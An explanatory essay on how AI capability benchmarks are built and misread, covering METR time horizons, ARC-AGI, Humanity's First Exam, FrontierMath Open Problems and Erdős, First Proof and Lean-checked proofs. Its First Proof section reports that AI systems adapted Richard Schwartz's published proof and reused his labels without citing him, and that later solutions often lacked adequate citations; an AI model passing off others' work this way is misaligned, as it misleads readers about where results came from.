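A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though many people think it means a model can work by itself for two hours. METR says that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model can't get a long horizon by doing many short tasks in a row. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

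The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, but it is also easy to misread as the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on every task, a second try would raise the chance of at least one success to 75%. With GPT-5's actual pattern, and assuming even odds on the mixed third, a second try would raise it only to about 58%.

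METR also warns against taking an eight-hour horizon to mean that a model can do a day of someone's job. Its testers come to each task with little background, like a new employee or a freelancer, while an experienced employee already knows the project. The tasks have clear instructions and a program that checks the result, but much real work has neither. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks and that their performance dropped substantially when their work was judged as a whole and not just by automatic tests.

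*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published for work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam calculated the extrapolated horizons by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's hours, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Still, gaps this large are a good reason not to treat an hour on METR's tasks as an hour of ordinary work.

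Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that unrealistic tasks lend a "sheen of rigor" to a story people already accept. This seems too harsh, since METR states many of the limits itself and has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different time horizons. But readers who see only the graph will miss those warnings.

The human times also don't measure difficulty evenly. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that the time a task takes people predicts its difficulty for AI well overall, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is not much harder for a model than one that takes 3 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

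They also estimated each model's ability from its successes and failures, without converting it into time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. So METR's graph may be a good record of how quickly models are improving at this kind of task, even if the hours on its axis are less accurate. The Epoch index doesn't use an outside unit such as time, so it can combine many more tests.

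In other fields, the time humans take to do a task may not be a useful measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian point out that human time correlated only weakly with AI success when METR tried the method on understanding videos. Another group found the same for a wide range of economically useful tasks.

### When the long tasks ran out

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. By early 2026, few tasks were left that the best models couldn't do. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take humans eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But it had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest, so the human times that made the scores easy to understand were becoming partly guesswork.

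The same month, Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main developers, wrote for METR (2026) that many people overstated how precise the measurements were. Horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, doubling about every three and a half months. At that rate, even a large error in one model's score may not change the overall trend much, but it matters a great deal to someone comparing two current models.

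The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." According to Tokenfeed, METR then put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added a warning to its graph that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

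*How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for leading models at the end of 2025, so one or two more successes would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Many of the tasks were in cybersecurity and machine learning, and a developer could train on similar ones. The article argues that developers already train hard on these subjects, so METR may be measuring what models are unusually good at. It says they have other reasons for this training and doesn't accuse them of doing it to improve their position on the graph.

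Recent models' time horizons also depend more on how the results are analyzed. METR (2026) found that correcting a mistake in its statistical model shortened them by up to 20%, while older models' horizons changed less.

METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026), adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

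The open-ended tasks were harder for the models. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's summary, MIT Technology Review reported that people had often misinterpreted the original graph. The longer tasks keep the measure useful for stronger models, but METR estimates how long they would take people. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to assume that such tasks will follow the same curve as the old ones.

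### Puzzles that anyone can follow

Another way to make a test readable is to use tasks simple enough to understand without a specialist's help, like the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI. When o3 nearly matched online workers on these puzzles at the end of 2024, a reader could easily have concluded that it handled new patterns about as well as an ordinary person.

In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released a harder set of similar puzzles. At least two people had solved each one within two attempts. The version of o3 that OpenAI released a month later solved about half of the original puzzles but only about 3% of the new ones. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solved about 85% of the new puzzles. ARC-AGI has since switched to interactive games, and in May 2026 Epoch AI tentatively listed it among the visual tests on which people still beat models.

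*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer test from Google researchers, with 544 easy questions designed around the AI mistakes that surprise people most. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each made up of an original and three variations with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

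The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. If one success in four tries was enough, they reached 100%. But when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variations, they averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4%.

Some of this drop is arithmetic. A person who is right 97% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The strict score therefore isn't evidence that the models lack an ability that a careful but imperfect person has. It is still useful, because a business that repeats an easy task thousands of times needs to know how often the model will get it wrong.

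Kelly and colleagues also chose the original questions partly for their effect on readers. A question qualified only if at least one of five models, including a small and cheap one, got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also had to pass a check for "Shock Value", meaning that failing it would look absurd for a model thought to be so capable. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes the error rate a poor guide to how models do on easy questions in general. Google has published a fifth of the questions, which readers can check without specialist knowledge.

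### What a human score would imply

Exams for people don't test what every candidate can already do. Olympiad judges, for example, don't check whether contestants can count the loops in a tangled drawing. We can safely assume that a human medallist can do this, but the medal isn't evidence of it, so a model that performs at medal level may not be able to.

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the corrected FrontierMath with scores close to 90%. The next month, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reported that Fable 5 got only three of 85 visual questions right. The questions included counting tangled loops and separate regions in pictures. Three people who took the same test averaged 96%. The best model, GPT-5.5, got nine questions right and scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of task.

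Readers who knew only Claude Fable 5's FrontierMath score would probably have expected it to count loops easily, while those who knew only its loop-counting results might have thought advanced mathematics was far beyond it. Both guesses would have been reasonable about a person but were wrong about this model. Glazer's expectation that o3 would easily win Olympiad gold had the same weakness, even though he knew the hidden problems well.

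A test's face validity can mislead readers. The visual questions do test whether a model can count loops, and the Olympiad does test whether it can write certain proofs. Readers go wrong when they assume that everything else they would infer about a person with that score also applies to the model. They are less likely to notice this mistake with a familiar test, because they feel they already know what the score means. FrontierMath is obscure enough that readers can tell they need help interpreting its scores.

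People disagree about how much a model's strange mistakes matter in practice. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got one of its analyst's favourite school problems wrong, and that some models advised walking to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned. The analyst thinks such mistakes are getting harder to find and have limited practical importance, because a model working on a larger task would probably notice and correct them. Kelly and colleagues, however, argue that many automated or urgent tasks need a model that people can trust to be right every time.

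Their results suggest that the answer depends on the kind of mistake. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text and symbols. Longer reasoning may correct an answer that leaves the car behind on a trip to the car wash, but it may not correct a misread picture unless the model can look at the picture again. The exam's single-turn questions didn't test whether tools would help with that.

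## Publishing problems that nobody has solved

Most of the tests described so far have known answers, which someone has to keep away from the models. An unsolved problem has no answer to leak, so its statement can go on a public website, where any mathematician can check it for mistakes. A model that has memorised everything written about the problem still has to solve it.

Marking becomes harder, though, because there is no stored answer to compare with. Epoch runs two public tests of this kind. FrontierMath: Open Problems checks each solution with a program written for that problem, and FrontierMath Erdős uses software to check a complete proof. A group of mathematicians called First Proof instead pays experts to read the proofs. The people who contribute its problems have already solved them but have not published the solutions.

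### Solutions that a program can check

Open Problems started in January 2026 with 14 problems and grew to 50 by the end of July. The solution to each is very hard to find but easy to check. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns filled with plus and minus signs so that any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The rows ++++, +−+−, ++−− and +−−+ form a Hadamard matrix of order 4. An ordinary computer can check one of order 668 in seconds by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. Searching blindly for one is hopeless, because the number of ways to fill the grid has about 134,000 digits. In August 2026 a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution and credited three people and Claude. Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI.

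Working mathematicians propose the problems. An editorial board, made up of Daniel Litt, Dan Romik and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, decides whether they matter enough. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers by who would care about a solution:

- Moderately interesting: the problem is at least ten years old and two independent teams have worked on it.
- Solid result: a strong researcher in the area would be happy to produce work like this regularly.
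- Major advance: a typical mathematician in a field as broad as number theory would take note.
- Breakthrough: a typical mathematician in any field would want to know.

Outsiders can use this scale without understanding the problems, but Epoch doesn't publish a percentage. It retires each problem once someone solves it, because later models could look up the solution. Epoch also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution its programs could accept. For example, a program can confirm that a grid is a Hadamard matrix, but not that no such grid exists.

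Epoch AI has had trouble both checking solutions and deciding how to credit them. It announced the test with one example problem from each tier. The example in the breakthrough tier asked for a method for deciding whether a single crossing change can untie a knot. Epoch removed it in July because its program couldn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough. The example in the major advance tier asked for a polynomial whose symmetries form a group called M23. A team solved it in August with help from AI, and one member said it would probably be impossible to separate the human and AI contributions sharply. Epoch first counted this as a human solution. In September it created a "human + AI" label for problems where AI was essential but didn't work alone, and applied it to several problems.

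The first problem AI solved was a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Brian had rated it moderately interesting and planned to publish the solution, possibly with further results prompted by the AI's ideas. In July Epoch decided the problem wasn't notable enough and dropped it from the benchmark, possibly because a conjecture from 2019 can't meet the ten-year rule. But Epoch had presented the benchmark as a way to record in advance how interesting each problem was, so that nobody could change the standard later. Dropping a problem after AI has solved it weakens that protection, even though Epoch recorded the change in public.

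### Proofs that software can check

Solving most open problems requires proving a general statement, not finding an object that a program can check. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a test built from such problems. Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of questions, some central to their fields and others nearly forgotten. Bloom runs a website that lists 1,217 of them, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from these that seemed especially difficult and interesting. Each had to be one whose solution, if found by a person, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Bloom calls the choice very personal. For example, seven of the problems concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), a favourite topic of Bloom's.

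A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules. Epoch also uses a tool from Lean's developers that rejects a submission if it changes the statement, redefines one of its terms or adds an assumption. People can therefore know that a proof is valid without trusting the model or following its ideas. Yang-Hui He says trust in mathematics is moving from the referee to the Lean compiler.

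Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Two successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%, and a model with a true rate of 3% would score zero about one time in eight. In repeat runs, Astra solved one of its two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four, so those successes weren't just luck. With larger budgets and different settings, it solved three more at least once, but Epoch keeps the additional solutions out of the score. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

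The official score also depended on a correction. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's harness calculated the model's costs at about half the eventual rate, which let it use nearly twice the intended budget. Epoch later recalculated the costs and removed a third solution because, at $405, it was over budget. Epoch reports this decision, so readers can judge it for themselves.

Having to write proofs in Lean probably lowers the scores too. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes as both simple to explain and mathematically deep. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. A Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mainly because it needed a deep theorem that was not yet in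 Lean's library. A model could find a correct argument like this one and run out of money before finishing the Lean version.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, which may not be the statement they meant. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no positive whole numbers satisfy x³ + y³ = z³. If someone types this into Lean and forgets the word "positive", a model can disprove it with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would correctly accept the disproof, even though it doesn't refute Fermat's Last Theorem.

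Mistakes in translating mathematics into formal statements are common. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), from researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, describes a public library of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean. Contributors have corrected 291 that didn't match the intended mathematics. An audit of 100 statements found at least 14 with this problem. Seven differed slightly from what was intended but were no easier, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

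This library supplied 50 of the 68 statements in FrontierMath Erdős. AI translated the other 18, and Bloom checked them. If the 50 had the same error rate as the audited sample, one or two of them would be weaker than the real conjecture. This estimate is rough because the audit covered solved problems and simple checks, not open conjectures.

Mathematicians will probably notice a weakened statement when a model proves it, because they then look closely at what was proved. The library's maintainers inspect every solution to an open conjecture for this reason. An impossible statement is harder to notice because it looks just like a difficult problem, as problems with faulty answer keys did in the original FrontierMath. In this library, at least, anyone who knows Lean can read the statements.

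Choosing simpler problems is one way to reduce the risk. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests models on 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, most of which can be stated using only elementary operations. But Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the conjectures' mathematical significance is uncertain.

### What a fixed test adds to an announcement

A company can announce that its model has solved a famous problem without running any benchmark. Tao objects in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, that most such evidence doesn't come from controlled conditions. Companies announce successes but not failures, and they often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing they used, how much people helped, or how far earlier literature had already gone towards the solution. Adamczewski and Bloom add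 that different models are rarely tested on the same problems, so nobody can tell which model is best or when models first became able to solve a given problem.

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, with 722 papers on 372 open problems, shows how much these details matter. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI's previous announcement had implied a rate of 45%. The table compares the release with Epoch's test:

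| Objection | OpenAI's October release | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| Selective reporting | 372 results from about 4,000 problems | Results for all 68 conjectures |
| Undisclosed cost | An average computing time per result | A $300 limit, and the cost of each solution |
| Human help | Prompts for only ten of the proofs | None during the run, with the code public |
| Contamination by earlier work | Hard to judge | No known solution in August 2026, but related work available |
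| No comparison between models | One model | Five models on the same conjectures |

A fixed test with published rules removes four of the five objections, but not the fifth, contamination. Choosing open problems removes it only in part, because a model can't copy a complete solution that doesn't exist but may need only a small change to a known method. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that a lot of good research works this way, and that experts may need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a stricter experiment proposed by Peter Sarnak. It would give a theorem prover only the elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture, withhold all outside data and theory, and test whether it could decide the question.

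Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026, with many of the solutions coming from OpenAI's release. That is 25% of the list, less than two months after the best score was 3%, but the 25% isn't any single model's score. OpenAI may have had a better model, made more attempts or given the model more help, and the release doesn't give outsiders enough information to tell these explanations apart. Money was probably not the main difference, since Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing.

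The solutions will now end up in training data. Epoch can exclude the solved conjectures when it tests newer models, but that would leave only 51 and make the score even coarser.

### Proofs that experts read

First Proof's problems come from mathematicians' current research, and experts mark the answers. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) collected ten problems from different fields, each with a proof of at most eight pages that had never been online. They ran four AI systems themselves, gave each 24 hours without human help, and published the problems, solutions, costs and referees' reports. Thirty experts reviewed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions.

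For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing solution. The best system was ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that mainly used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gives its score as six or seven, because some solutions were on the border between minor and major revisions. With only ten problems, one borderline decision changes the score by ten percentage points.

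The contributors wrote down beforehand how hard they thought their problems were. These estimates give readers a human comparison, but they turned out to be a poor guide to what the systems could do. Larry Guth spent about two weeks on a geometry problem, working on it a third of the time, and no system made substantial progress on it. Three specialists needed four to five weeks for a problem about random processes, but one system solved it by a different route that impressed the referees.

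Expert readers also noticed uncited borrowing, which Lean would have missed. Richard Schwartz contributed a variation on his own published theorem about paper Möbius bands. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof, and two of them even reused his labels without citing his paper. The referees thought a journal would probably have rejected such a submission at once. First Proof still passed these solutions, because its rules didn't allow a correct proof to rank below "minor revisions". The problem was new, but the theorem it was based on was already published, so Tao's concern about earlier literature applies even to a carefully guarded question.

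First Proof (2026) published a third batch of problems in October. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of ten for $1,888. Astra alone solved seven for $36, and a system based on the open model Kimi K3 solved none. The problems were new, so the improvement over June doesn't measure progress exactly. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations.

Within about five weeks, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 70% on First Proof and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős. These scores make sense to a reader who knows how the problems were chosen. Astra could answer nearly all of Epoch's hardest questions with known answers and most questions that specialists had recently settled with short proofs, but it could rarely settle a prominent open conjecture for $300.

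### The Erdős–Sós conjecture

One of the additional conjectures that Astra solved shows how much a reader can judge when everything is public. A graph is a set of dots with lines joining some of them, and a tree is a connected graph without loops, such as a chain or a star. In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a graph with n dots and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines contains every tree with k dots, as long as n is at least k.

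For four-dot trees in a six-dot graph, the formula gives 6. Six lines don't guarantee such a tree, because they could form two separate triangles, which have only three dots each. With seven lines, the graph must contain both a chain of four dots and a star with three arms.

Astra's proof counts the same thing in two ways. Put all the dots in some order, then choose a dot that is joined to the first one. Each dot comes first in (n − 1)! orderings, and the number of choices is then the number of lines at that dot. Adding these up over all the dots counts every line twice, so a graph with m lines gives a total of 2m(n − 1)!. Astra then showed, building up from smaller trees, that if some tree with k dots is missing from the graph, the total can't exceed (k − 2)n!. So

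2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!

Dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more lines than that must contain all of these trees, as Erdős and Sós conjectured.

Many readers can follow the statement and the first count, and Lean has checked the rest. They can also see that Astra succeeded in one of three attempts, and that the solution cost $363, which is over the limit, so it doesn't count toward the official score. But they need specialists to tell them whether the result matters, such as the mathematician Fan Chung, who described the problem in her collection of Erdős problems as "one of the most tantalizing problems in extremal graph theory".

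The proof is also surprisingly short. That could mean the conjecture was easier than everyone thought, but mathematicians had tried for six decades and proved only special cases. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary* on Open Problems, Bloom warns that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem's difficulty until someone found a simple proof, and that some ratings may have to change in hindsight. Litt expects people to understand what such solutions show about AI much better in retrospect. But if every short proof lowered a problem's rating, AI could never get credit for finding an elegant one.

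Another of Astra's solutions is much harder to assess. It proves a conjecture by Erdős and Miklós Simonovits about how many lines a graph can have before it must contain a given smaller graph. Lean accepted the proof, and Bloom considers it the most difficult of the five. But mathematicians haven't yet worked out how it relates to the many special cases already proved, so they can't say how much of it is new.
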